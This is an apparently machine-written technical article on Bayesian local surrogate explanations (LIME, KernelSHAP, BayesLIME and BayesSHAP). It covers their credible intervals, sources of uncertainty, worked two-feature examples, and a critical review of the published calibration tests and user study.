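# Bayesian local surrogate models and the uncertainty of feature-importance explanations

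## Local surrogate explanations and Bayesian regression

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. The complicated model is a black box, which a user can query for predictions but not inspect. The user makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, queries the black box on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the feature pushed this prediction up. Bayesian versions of the method treat the coefficients as uncertain and give each a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the probability, usually 95%. The quantity that this range describes depends on how the regression works.

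### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the best-known local surrogate, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME first represents the input as a set of parts that can each be present or absent. The parts are words in a document and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image, where absent superpixels are greyed out. The original input is a row of ones, and a perturbation z is the same row with some ones switched to zero. LIME randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, rebuilds the corresponding text or image, and queries the black box on it. An image cut into 20 superpixels has just over a million possible perturbations, so in practice LIME uses only a small sample of them.

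Each perturbation gets a proximity weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/ℓ²), where D is a distance from the explained input x and ℓ, the kernel width, determines how fast the weight falls off. Now collect the n perturbations as the rows of a matrix Z, the black box's predictions f(z) in a vector Y, and the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W. The coefficients φ, the feature importances, minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\,[f(z_i)-\phi^{T}z_i]^2+\lVert\phi\rVert^2 .$$

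The sum is weighted least squares: an error on a perturbation close to the input costs more than an equal error far away. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls every coefficient a little towards zero and keeps the problem solvable when there are fewer perturbations than features. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\phi=(Z^{T}WZ+I)^{-1}Z^{T}WY .$$

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) start from this solution in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* when they put credible intervals on LIME's coefficients. They print the objective without the penalty, but the identity matrix I in their solution comes from that penalty. As n grows, ZᵀWZ grows and I stays the same size, so the penalty matters mainly in small samples. Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted short explanations, so they first chose a handful of features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero,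 and then fitted the weights of those features by least squares.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the same regression, with other weights and no penalty, recovers Shapley values, a notion from cooperative game theory. To get a feature's Shapley value, one adds the features to the input one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when the feature in question arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders. With M features, of which |z| are present in a perturbation, the weight that makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values is

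$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)} .$$

For four features, this weight is 0.25 when one or three are present and 0.125 when two are. It is infinite when none or all are present, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on the empty and the full input. Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, therefore gives a lot of weight to perturbations with nearly everything removed, which LIME's kernel weights least.

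### Why one run is not enough

Either method returns a list of numbers without indicating how much a second run would change them. Slack and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories and demographic attributes for 6,172 defendants, with a random forest as the black box predicting rearrest within two years. For one defendant, the feature importances LIME produced with 100 perturbations contradicted those it produced with 2,000. Slack and colleagues then drew credible intervals around the coefficients, which showed that the first list was less reliable. With 100 perturbations, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, whereas with 2,000, "Female" clearly was.

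The obvious remedy is to draw more perturbations, but each one requires another query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image classifier. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that a 20-second limit on their own hardware allowed only about 100 perturbations of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. Three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different superpixels.

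The black box normally returns the same prediction for the same input, but the answers still vary because the surrogate fits a linear function to a nonlinear one. For example, if a black box outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, the best linear surrogate across all four combinations, equally weighted, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 (with an intercept and no penalty). If a small sample misses the combination in which only the first feature is present, the surrogate fits the remaining three points exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 0. If it instead misses the combination in which only the second feature is present, the coefficients are 0 and 1. If the black box were linear, any three of the four points would give the correct coefficients.

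Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant perturbations get little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested this in a 2019 workshop paper, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (which Slack and colleagues cite with Tan as first author). They built synthetic data with eight features and a known decision tree, in which three features mattered in each of six regions. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. Different runs could select different features. More seriously, LIME consistently picked the three features that the tree used to split the data into regions, and in several regions it largely missed the features that mattered there. The three correct features emerged for one point when Zhang and colleagues drew its perturbations with a tenth of the default spread, but more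 runs at the default spread would not have corrected the error.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues found that LIME's explanations of a COMPAS model were stable. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME kept selecting the same five features. This is compatible with the example from Slack and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues recorded which features LIME selected, a looser test than comparing the features' order or coefficients. They also explained a different model, which they had trained to mimic the COMPAS risk labels.

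### Four sources of uncertainty

Imagine running the regression with unlimited perturbations from a given sampling rule and with given weights. The coefficients would settle at

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(z)\,(f(z)-\phi^{T}z)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over the sampling rule. These are the target coefficients. The error of an actual surrogate at a perturbation z then splits in two:

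$$f(z)-\hat\phi^{T}z=\underbrace{f(z)-\phi^{*T}z}_{\text{misfit}}+\underbrace{(\phi^{*}-\hat\phi)^{T}z}_{\text{from sampling error}} .$$

Sampling error is the gap between fitted and target coefficients that comes from using a finite number of perturbations. It shrinks with more queries, but misfit does not. In the two-feature example, the target coefficients are both 0.5, and a surrogate with exactly those values is still wrong by 0.25 on every combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user.

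The choice of neighbourhood is a third source of uncertainty. It differs from the other two because changing the kernel width or sampling rule changes φ* itself. The synthetic experiment of Zhang and colleagues is an example, and Zhao and colleagues warn that changing the kernel settings can reverse an explanation. They know of no effective way to find the best setting, so users try several and see whether the explanations make sense. A user with no reason to prefer one width over another is still unsure what to conclude, even if choosing a width is arguably more a choice of which question to answer than an uncertainty about the answer.

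Finally, training f on other data, or with another random seed, would have given a somewhat different black box with different target coefficients. LIME ignores this variation because it takes the predictions of one trained model as given. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes the related point that LIME works on point predictions and ignores the model's uncertainty about them, so a clear explanation of an uncertain prediction can create false confidence.

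Zhang and colleagues listed three sources of uncertainty, which only partly overlap with the ones listed here: the randomness of sampling, the sensitivity to settings such as sample size and spread, and the variation in how credible the model looks from one input to the next. As an example of the third, on newsgroup posts about electronics and cryptography, LIME picked sensible words such as "crypto" for one document and uninformative words for another. This is hardly uncertainty about an explanation, because the classifier may really have relied on the uninformative words, in which case LIME's explanation was correct.

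### Bayesian regression with one coefficient

For a surrogate with a single coefficient φ, Bayesian regression starts with a prior, the probability distribution of φ before any queries. The likelihood is the probability of the observed predictions for each possible value of φ, calculated here by modeling each prediction as φz plus a normally distributed error. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution of φ after the queries. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

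With a normal prior the posterior is normal too. Zhao and colleagues, whose BayLIME uses the prior to bring outside knowledge into an explanation, work out its mean for a numerical feature whose perturbations come from a standard normal distribution:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\phi_{LS} .$$

Here μ₀ is the prior mean and φ̂_LS is the least-squares estimate without a penalty. The prior and the error have precisions (one over the variance) λ and α, and w is the proximity weight shared by all n perturbations. The posterior precision is λ + αwn. If w is 1, the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 0.2 (so λ = α = 25), μ₀ is 0 and the least-squares estimate is 0.30, then with 24 perturbations the posterior mean is 0.288 and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37. With 99 perturbations and the same estimate, the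 mean is 0.297 and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.34. In this example the prior has the same weight as one extra perturbation. The ridge penalty above has exactly the same effect, because it is equivalent to a prior centred on zero.

A confidence interval is defined by repeated sampling, with φ treated as fixed. If one repeatedly drew new perturbations and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true coefficient. A credible interval gives the probability that φ lies within a range, given the one set of perturbations actually drawn, and it holds only if one accepts the prior and the likelihood. The two intervals are often nearly the same. In the example with 99 perturbations, the 95% confidence interval also runs from 0.26 to 0.34.

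Proximity weights can make credible and confidence intervals differ even when the prior is flat. In *Local Bayesian Regression*, Hjort (2026) raises each data point's likelihood to the power of its weight, reasoning that a local model deserves less trust farther from the point of interest. For the simplest local model, a weighted average, the posterior variance is then σ²/Σw, where σ² is the error variance. If the error variance is the same at all distances, the variance of that average over repeated samples is σ²Σw²/(Σw)², which is smaller whenever some weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. If half the points have weight 1 and half have weight 0.2, and σ² is known, the credible interval is about 7% wider than the confidence interval.

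A stated level of 95% therefore needs checking. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their intended value, and intervals are calibrated if their coverage equals their stated level. For a surrogate's intervals, that value is usually the target coefficient. Computing it exactly would take unlimited perturbations, so it is approximated by a fit on a very large number of them. Calibration in this sense does not measure how well the surrogate fits the black box. In the two-feature example, an interval that contains 0.5 for each feature counts as a success, although adding either feature alone to an empty input does not change the black box's output.

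### Forerunners

Bayesian regression with local weights is older than LIME. Slack and colleagues cite a note by Moore (1995), *Locally Weighted Bayesian Regression*, for their posterior distributions. Moore and Schneider, in *Memory-based Stochastic Optimization*, applied the technique to industrial processes in which every experiment is expensive. They weighted past experiments by their distance from the setting of interest, put broad priors on the coefficients and the noise, and used the resulting posterior to decide which experiment to run next. Their measurements were noisy, so the same setting could give different results on different days. A deterministic black box has no such noise, so when the regression is used in LIME, the error term has to represent the surrogate's misfit instead.

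In *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018) used Bayesian regression to explain black-box models, but with a global surrogate. They approximated the whole model with a mixture of linear regressions, each covering a cluster of inputs, and explained a single prediction by the coefficients of the regression that best matched it. Their priors act as elastic nets, penalties that combine ridge and lasso and handle correlated features better. These priors leave the posterior without a closed form, so Guo and colleagues had to simulate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long sequence of random samples. Slack and colleagues later reduced the mixture to one component and timed it on an image classifier, where one explanation took 139.2 seconds, compared with 20.3 seconds for their own closed-form method.

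## BayesLIME and BayesSHAP: credible intervals for feature importances

Slack and colleagues first posted their method in August 2020 and published the final version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They keep the weighted regression used in LIME and KernelSHAP and add a probability model to it. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's proximity weights and BayesSHAP when it uses KernelSHAP's weights. Both versions return feature importances, a credible interval for each, and a number for how well the surrogate fits the black box.

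### The probability model

The likelihood treats each prediction of the black box as the surrogate's prediction plus an error:

$$f(z)=\phi^{T}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right).$$

The error variance is σ² for a perturbation with weight 1 and 4σ² for one with weight 0.25, so the typical error is twice as large at the lower weight. Under this model, a surrogate that fits well at the input should fit worse farther away. Here ε is the surrogate's misfit, which the model treats as if it were drawn at random for each query.

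Slack and colleagues then choose two priors:

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2).$$

The prior on σ² is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. It is equivalent to having already seen n₀ errors whose average square was σ₀². Slack and colleagues set n₀ and σ₀² close to zero, which makes the prior equivalent to almost no observations, and call this setting uninformative. They recommend it because users are unlikely to know anything in advance about how the black box behaves near the input.

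However, "uninformative" describes only the prior on σ². The prior on φ has no setting that lets a user weaken it. It centres every coefficient on zero with a standard deviation of σ, which is also the standard deviation of the error at weight 1. Under this prior, the coefficients are therefore expected to be about as large as the surrogate's errors. If the black box is close to linear around the input, the coefficients may be many times larger than the errors, which would make the prior badly wrong.

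### The posterior

Because these priors match the form of the likelihood, the posterior has an exact formula. With Z, W and Y as before (the perturbations, their weights and the black box's predictions), the three quantities to compute are

$$V=(Z^{T}WZ+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{T}WY,$$

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[(Y-Z\hat\phi)^{T}W(Y-Z\hat\phi)+\hat\phi^{T}\hat\phi\right].$$

With n₀ near zero, the posterior is then

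$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,Z,Y\sim N(\hat\phi,\sigma^2V),\qquad \sigma^2\mid Z,Y\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n,s^2).$$

For other values of n₀, the second distribution has n₀ + n in place of n and a weighted average of σ₀² and s² in place of s².

The posterior mean φ̂ is the ridge solution that LIME already produces. To see why, fix σ² and take the logarithm of the posterior density. Up to a constant, it is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\,[f(z_i)-\phi^{T}z_i]^2+\lVert\phi\rVert^2\right].$$

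The bracket is LIME's objective, so the coefficients that minimise it are at the peak of the posterior. Because the posterior is normal, its peak is also its mean. σ² scales the whole bracket, so it determines how sharp the peak is but not where it lies. This depends on the prior variance of φ being proportional to σ². If the prior variance were fixed, the strength of the ridge penalty would vary with σ², and the posterior mean would no longer match LIME's coefficients.

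The ridge penalty is also equivalent to extra data. If we add one imaginary perturbation per feature, with only that feature present, a weight of 1 and a prediction of zero, an unpenalised regression gives exactly the same φ̂. The term φ̂ᵀφ̂ in s² is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors on these imaginary perturbations. Large coefficients therefore raise the estimated error variance, even if the surrogate fits every real query perfectly.

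For an interval on one coefficient, the uncertainty about σ² has to be averaged out. The result is a Student t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. For the coefficient of feature j,

$$\phi_j\mid Z,Y\sim t_n\!\left(\hat\phi_j,\;s^2V_{jj}\right),$$

so the 95% credible interval is φ̂ⱼ ± c·s·√Vⱼⱼ. The multiplier c is 2.78 for four perturbations, 1.98 for a hundred, and 1.96 in the limit.

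Vⱼⱼ depends only on the perturbations the user drew and their weights, so the predictions affect the interval's width only through s. A poor fit increases s and widens the interval, but s multiplies a quantity that shrinks with more queries. With enough queries, the interval becomes arbitrarily narrow even if the surrogate fits very poorly.

### An example with two features

Suppose the input has two features, so that there are four possible perturbations. The black box returns the following predictions.

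| Perturbation | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), both features present | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1,0), only the first | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0,1), only the second | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0,0), neither | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The entries of ZᵀWZ are sums of weights. The first feature is present in perturbations with weights 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, and so is the second. Both are present only in the perturbation with weight 1. Adding the identity matrix and inverting gives

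$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1\\1&2.5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.476&-0.190\\-0.190&0.476\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector ZᵀWY is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = (1.2, 1.1). Multiplying it by V gives φ̂ = (0.362, 0.295).

The surrogate's errors on the four perturbations are 0.243, 0.238, 0.105 and 0.200. Their weighted squares add to 0.103, and the squared coefficients add another 0.218. Dividing the total by four gives s² = 0.080. The scale of the first coefficient's t distribution is √(0.080 × 0.476) = 0.195, and multiplying it by 2.78 gives a 95% interval of 0.36 ± 0.54, or −0.18 to 0.90. The interval for the second coefficient has the same width and runs from −0.25 to 0.84.

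In this example, two-thirds of s² comes from the squared coefficients, and hence from the prior. The prior also changed the estimates, which would be 0.56 and 0.36 without the ridge penalty. When only the first feature was present, the black box returned 0.6, with a weight of 0.5, but the imaginary perturbation has an output of 0 for the same input, with a weight of 1.

The negative entries in V mean that if one coefficient is larger than its estimate, the other is probably smaller. This relationship can't be seen from the separate intervals. Each of them includes zero, but the interval for the sum of the coefficients, 0.66 ± 0.59, does not. The interval for the difference is 0.07 ± 0.91, so there is almost no evidence about which feature matters more. The interval for the difference is the one to use when comparing two features, because overlap between their separate intervals is only a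 rough guide.

### What happens with more queries

Now suppose the user queries each of the four perturbations 25 times, 100 queries in all. The black box returns the same four predictions every time. The estimate for the first coefficient rises to 0.55, and its interval shrinks to ±0.04.

The extra 96 queries added no information. After the first four, the user already knew the black box's output for every combination of the two features and could have calculated the target coefficients exactly (0.56 and 0.36, if the sampling rule draws all four combinations equally often). Yet the interval was 15 times wider after four queries than after 100. It narrowed because the model counts each query as new evidence about a random error, even though the error for a given perturbation is fixed. This matters little for an image with 20 superpixels, where a run rarely draws the same perturbation twice.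 But a table with eight features that are either present or absent has only 256 possible perturbations, so a run of 1,000 queries has to repeat many of them.

The narrower interval, from 0.51 to 0.58, also excludes both actual effects of the first feature, which raises the prediction by 0.4 when the second feature is absent and by 0.5 when it is present. The surrogate as written has no intercept, so it has to predict 0 when both features are absent, although the black box returns 0.2 there. The coefficients compensate for the missing 0.2. With an unpenalised intercept, the first target coefficient would be 0.47, between the two actual effects. Both 0.56 and 0.47 are legitimate targets, and the interval doesn't help a user choose between them.

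Slack and colleagues prove in general that, as the number of perturbations grows, the posterior variance of φ goes to zero and φ̂ converges to a fixed φ*. In the proof they write the predictions as Y = Zφ* + ε, with errors that average out to zero. The estimates converge to φ* even if the black box isn't a linear function plus random noise, because φ* is defined as the coefficients for which the weighted misfit is uncorrelated with every feature. The misfit therefore averages out in the sums that determine φ̂. However, how wide the interval should be for a finite number of perturbations does depend on the assumption about the errors.

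The model assumes that squared misfit grows in proportion to 1/π(z). But a predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, so its misfit can't keep growing as the weights approach zero. Suppose misfit is the same size at all distances. In the example used above for Hjort's weighting, the local model is a weighted average, and half the points have weight 1 and half have weight 0.2. For a large sample, s² is then 0.6 times the true squared misfit, because the distant points add little to the sum but count fully in n. The resulting credible interval is about 17% narrower than the confidence interval, whereas Hjort's interval, with the error variance known, was about 7% wider. The two approaches give the same estimate and differ only in whether the error variance is fixed or learned from the data. Whether the BayesLIME interval is too narrow in practice depends on how misfit really changes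 with distance. In Slack and colleagues' own tests, coverage was near 95% for BayesLIME and near 90% for BayesSHAP.

### BayesSHAP and the ridge penalty

Slack and colleagues also equate the posterior mean of BayesSHAP with KernelSHAP's estimate. This match is looser because KernelSHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, has no ridge penalty. In the two-feature example, the first feature raises the prediction by 0.4 or 0.5 depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The second feature's is 0.25. If the surrogate must still match the black box exactly on the full and empty inputs, adding a penalty of 1 changes the coefficients to 0.38 and 0.32. The penalty pulls them towards each other because their sum is fixed.

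The size of this effect depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the finite weights by a constant changes nothing in KernelSHAP, but it does change the estimates when the penalty is fixed at 1. With 20 features, a perturbation with ten features present has a weight of about one in a million, so even thousands of them together would weigh much less than the imaginary perturbations. An implementation can avoid the problem by rescaling the weights, or by drawing perturbations in proportion to their weights and then counting each one equally. Either way, the posterior mean approaches the Shapley values only when the data outweigh the penalty.

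### Details that change in software

Implementations depart from the formulas in ways that affect the intervals. For example, *Source code for tint.attr.models.bayes_linear*, a module of the Python library tint, implements Slack and colleagues' regression but adds an intercept, which the ridge penalty shrinks along with the coefficients. For the four queries above, this gives an intercept of 0.24 and coefficients of 0.26 and 0.19, with an interval of ±0.48 around the first coefficient.

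The module also lets the user switch off the ridge penalty. This removes the identity matrix from V but leaves the squared coefficients, including the squared intercept, in s², where they don't belong without a prior on φ. On the four queries, the unpenalised surrogate with an intercept fits almost perfectly, and more than 99% of s² would come from those squared coefficients. A user who turns off the penalty to get a more neutral estimate would then get intervals whose widths depend mostly on the size of the coefficients.

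A smaller issue is that the module estimates its intervals by sampling instead of using the t distribution's exact formula. It draws coefficients from the posterior and takes the 95th percentile of their distances from φ̂. By default, it makes as many draws as there were perturbations. With 100 draws, the percentile varies by roughly 10% between runs on identical data. Using the exact formula would remove that variation with no drawback.

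### The second measure, P(ε=0)

The credible intervals shrink to zero with enough perturbations even when the surrogate fits poorly, so Slack and colleagues report a second measure for the quality of the fit. Slack (2022) compared the two measures in a talk, *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*. As perturbations are added, uncertainty about the feature importances goes to zero, while uncertainty about the error converges to the error of the explanation. More uncertainty about the error remains when the black box is nonlinear.

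The measure comes from the posterior distribution of ε for a perturbation with weight 1, which is a t distribution centred on zero with n degrees of freedom and scale s. Slack and colleagues evaluate its density at zero and write the result as P(ε=0):

$$P(\varepsilon=0)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2\right)\sqrt{n\pi}}\cdot\frac1s .$$

Here π is the number 3.14159…, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Despite the notation, P(ε=0) is a probability density, not a probability, since the probability that a continuous quantity is exactly zero is always zero. In the example with four queries, the first factor is 0.375 and s is 0.283, so P(ε=0) is 1.32, whereas a probability can't exceed 1.

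The first factor barely changes with n, rising from 0.375 for four perturbations to 0.398 for a hundred and 0.399 in the limit. For practical purposes, P(ε=0) is therefore 0.4/s, and ranking explanations by it is the same as ranking them by s, from smallest to largest. Once the squared coefficients are a negligible part of s², the ranking is by the weighted average of the squared residuals, which one can calculate for ordinary LIME without a Bayesian model.

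How many queries that takes depends on how good the fit is. The figures below are for the two-feature example, with all four perturbations queried equally often.

| Queries | First coefficient | 95% interval | s | P(ε=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | ±0.54 | 0.283 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.55 | ±0.04 | 0.086 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.56 | ±0 | 0.055 | 7.3 |

Even at 100 queries, more than half of s² comes from the squared coefficients because the residuals are so small. The measure more than triples between the first and second rows, although the black box and the neighbourhood are the same. Two explanations are therefore comparable only if they use about the same number of queries, or so many that the prior no longer matters.

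P(ε=0) also depends on the units of the black box's output. If the black box returned percentages instead of probabilities, P(ε=0) would fall from 1.32 to 0.013 with no change in the quality of the explanation. Similarly, halving every proximity weight halves the weighted residuals and so raises P(ε=0) by about 40% in a large sample, without changing the surrogate's coefficients. Narrowing the kernel lowers the weight of every perturbation except the input itself, so any resulting increase in P(ε=0) may come from the lower weights alone.

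The same distribution also gives a measure that is easier to interpret, the probability that the error is smaller than a tolerance the user chooses. In the example, the probability that the error is below 0.1 is 26% after four queries and 75% after a hundred, though this measure also depends on the weights. At the explained input itself, the user does not need a distribution, because they can query the black box and subtract the surrogate's prediction. After four queries, the surrogate predicts 0.66 there and the black box returns 0.9, an error of 0.24, yet the model still centres ε on zero.

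### Computing time

Because the posterior is exact, the intervals take little computation. Finding V requires inverting a matrix with one row per feature, and LIME already has to do this or something equivalent for its point estimate. Slack and colleagues compared their methods with Guo and colleagues' reduced mixture model on one ImageNet photograph, with the image classifier VGG16 as the black box. BayesSHAP took 21.1 seconds, about as long as BayesLIME, and both were nearly seven times as fast as the mixture model.

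Since that was a single photograph, the exact ratio doesn't mean much. Inverting a matrix with a few dozen rows takes far less than a second, so most of BayesLIME's 20 seconds probably went into rebuilding images and querying VGG16. With a slower black box, both methods would spend more time on queries and the ratio would shrink.

### The user study

Slack and colleagues also compared BayesLIME with LIME in a user study. They masked the parts that one method or the other ranked as most important in images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to guess the digits. Masking the parts that matter should make a digit harder to recognise, so a higher error rate suggests a better explanation. Participants were wrong on 30.7% of the images masked according to BayesLIME and 25.7% of those masked according to LIME.

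It isn't obvious why there should be any difference, since the two methods produce the same coefficients from the same perturbations and weights, and would mask the same parts of the image. The difference must then come from how Slack and colleagues generated or selected the explanations, for example from using the uncertainty estimates to choose the settings. That could be a real advantage of having intervals, but for whoever tunes the method. The participants never saw an interval, so the study doesn't test whether intervals help people judge an explanation. It also measures which parts of a digit people need to recognise it, and a classifier may rely on others.

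The reported statistics are also inconsistent with each other. Slack and colleagues give a standard error of 0.003 and a p-value of 0.028. If each error rate had a standard error of 0.003, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.004. The observed difference of 0.05 would then be almost 12 standard errors, and the p-value would be far below one in a billion. A p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error for the difference of 0.023 if the test was two-sided or 0.026 if it was one-sided, and so about 0.016 or 0.019 for each rate.

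Given the number of participants, the standard error seems to be the mistaken figure. If the answers are independent, an error rate of about 30% has a standard error of 0.003 only after more than 20,000 answers per method, or about 700 from each of the 31 participants. The p-value would require roughly 600 to 800 answers per method, or about 20 to 25 per person, which is feasible. But answers from one person are probably correlated, and a test that ignores this would overstate the evidence. The five-point difference may be real, but it is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the printed standard error suggests.

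## Testing whether the intervals are calibrated

To test the coverage of their intervals, Slack and colleagues fitted the surrogate to 100 perturbations of each input and recorded the 95% credible intervals. They then fitted the same surrogate, with the same kind of weights, to 10,000 perturbations and used the new coefficients in place of the target coefficients, counting how many of the intervals contained them.

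### Coverage with 100 perturbations

Slack and colleagues used COMPAS, German Credit (a table of 1,000 loan applicants, each labelled a good or bad customer), MNIST digits and photographs from four ImageNet classes. The black boxes were random forests for the two tabular datasets, a small neural network for the digits and VGG16 for the photographs, which were divided into 20 superpixels each. The figures are the percentages of intervals that contained the reference coefficient.

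| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, corn | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, broccoli | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet, French bulldog | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, scuba diver | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| MNIST, digit 3 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 97.2 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
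| MNIST, digit 6 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| MNIST, digit 7 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

BayesLIME does well. Its 95% intervals contain the reference value 95.2% of the time on average, with a range from 91.4% to 97.2%. BayesSHAP averages 93.3%, but six of its 13 results lie between 87.9% and 91.8%. On COMPAS, its intervals missed the reference value 12.1% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%. Slack and colleagues describe both methods as well calibrated, but the range they give for BayesSHAP in their text, 89.2% to 98.4%, leaves out the COMPAS result.

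The reference coefficients also have sampling error. With 100 times as many perturbations, this error is about a tenth as large as the error under test, and it would lower the measured coverage of a perfect interval by only about 0.1 points. Chance has a larger effect, because a set of 100 photographs yields only 2,000 intervals. If these were independent, a coverage of 95% would have a standard error of about half a point. But the 20 intervals for one photograph share the same perturbations and the same s, so the real standard error is larger, and gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The shortfall on COMPAS is too big to explain this way, since the test set was a fifth of the data, or more than 1,200 defendants.

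The experiment had no baseline. Slack and colleagues justify this by saying that no other method gave uncertainty estimates for LIME and SHAP. However, they could have tested whether the Bayesian model improves on the standard errors of an ordinary weighted regression, which would have required no extra queries.

### Changing the prior on the error variance

These results use the recommended prior on σ², with n₀ and σ₀² close to zero. Slack and colleagues also tested BayesLIME on the digit 4 with 25 combinations of n₀ and σ₀². The grid below shows the coverage percentages. Each row is a value of σ₀², the squared error the prior expects, and each column is a value of n₀, the number of observations the prior is worth.

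| σ₀² | n₀ = 0.00001 | n₀ = 0.1 | n₀ = 1 | n₀ = 10 | n₀ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 72.2 |
| 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lowest coverage, 72.2%, comes from a prior that sets the expected error near zero and has as much weight as the 100 real perturbations. This prior roughly halves the estimated error variance, which makes the intervals about 30% narrower. Narrowing a calibrated interval by that much would reduce its coverage to about 84%, so this explains only half of the drop.

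At the other extreme, nine of the 25 settings have 100% coverage, which is also a calibration failure because the intervals are far too wide. Most of these priors are implausible, though, since they expect squared errors of 1 or more for predictions between 0 and 1. Only 11 of the 25 settings have coverage within two percentage points of 95%, yet Slack and colleagues conclude that calibration is robust to these settings. A fairer summary is that the recommended setting works and that users shouldn't move far from it. The grid also leaves the prior on φ unchanged, so it doesn't show what happens with a confident but wrong prior on the coefficients, which BayLIME allows.

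### What the intervals had to contain

Because the reference came from the same surrogate, the coverage experiment measures sampling error and not misfit. Slack and colleagues also ran one test in which they knew the true coefficients. They built a function of two variables that is linear within each quadrant of the plane:

| Quadrant | f(x, y) |
|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | 0.3x + 0.2y |
| x > 0, y ≤ 0 | 0.2x − 0.1y |
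| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −x − 0.05y |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | −0.8x + 0.2y |

The correct explanation of a point is the pair of coefficients in its quadrant. Slack and colleagues measured how far BayesLIME's estimates were from these coefficients and plotted that distance against the width of the widest interval. They found that explanations with narrower intervals were closer to the correct coefficients.

This shows that the widths carry some information, but it doesn't test coverage. Anything that reduces sampling error, such as drawing more perturbations, reduces both the distance and the width. The same pattern would have appeared if every interval had been half as wide as it should be.

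The function also shows how a calibrated interval can mislead. At a point just to the right of x = 0, with y well above zero, the correct coefficient for x is 0.3. In a symmetric neighbourhood, half of the perturbations fall on the other side of x = 0, where the coefficient is −0.8, and the best straight line with an intercept has a slope of about −0.25. With enough perturbations, the interval narrows around −0.25 and excludes the correct coefficient, which has the opposite sign, but the interval would still count as a success in the coverage experiment.

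In a second illustration, Slack and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times on a linear and a nonlinear toy function, with 25 or 250 perturbations, and ran BayesLIME once in each case. LIME's estimates varied more with fewer perturbations and on the nonlinear function. BayesLIME's intervals were widest on the nonlinear function with 25 perturbations. This is useful because a user would rather run the method once than 1,000 times, but the result is again about how much the estimates vary between runs.

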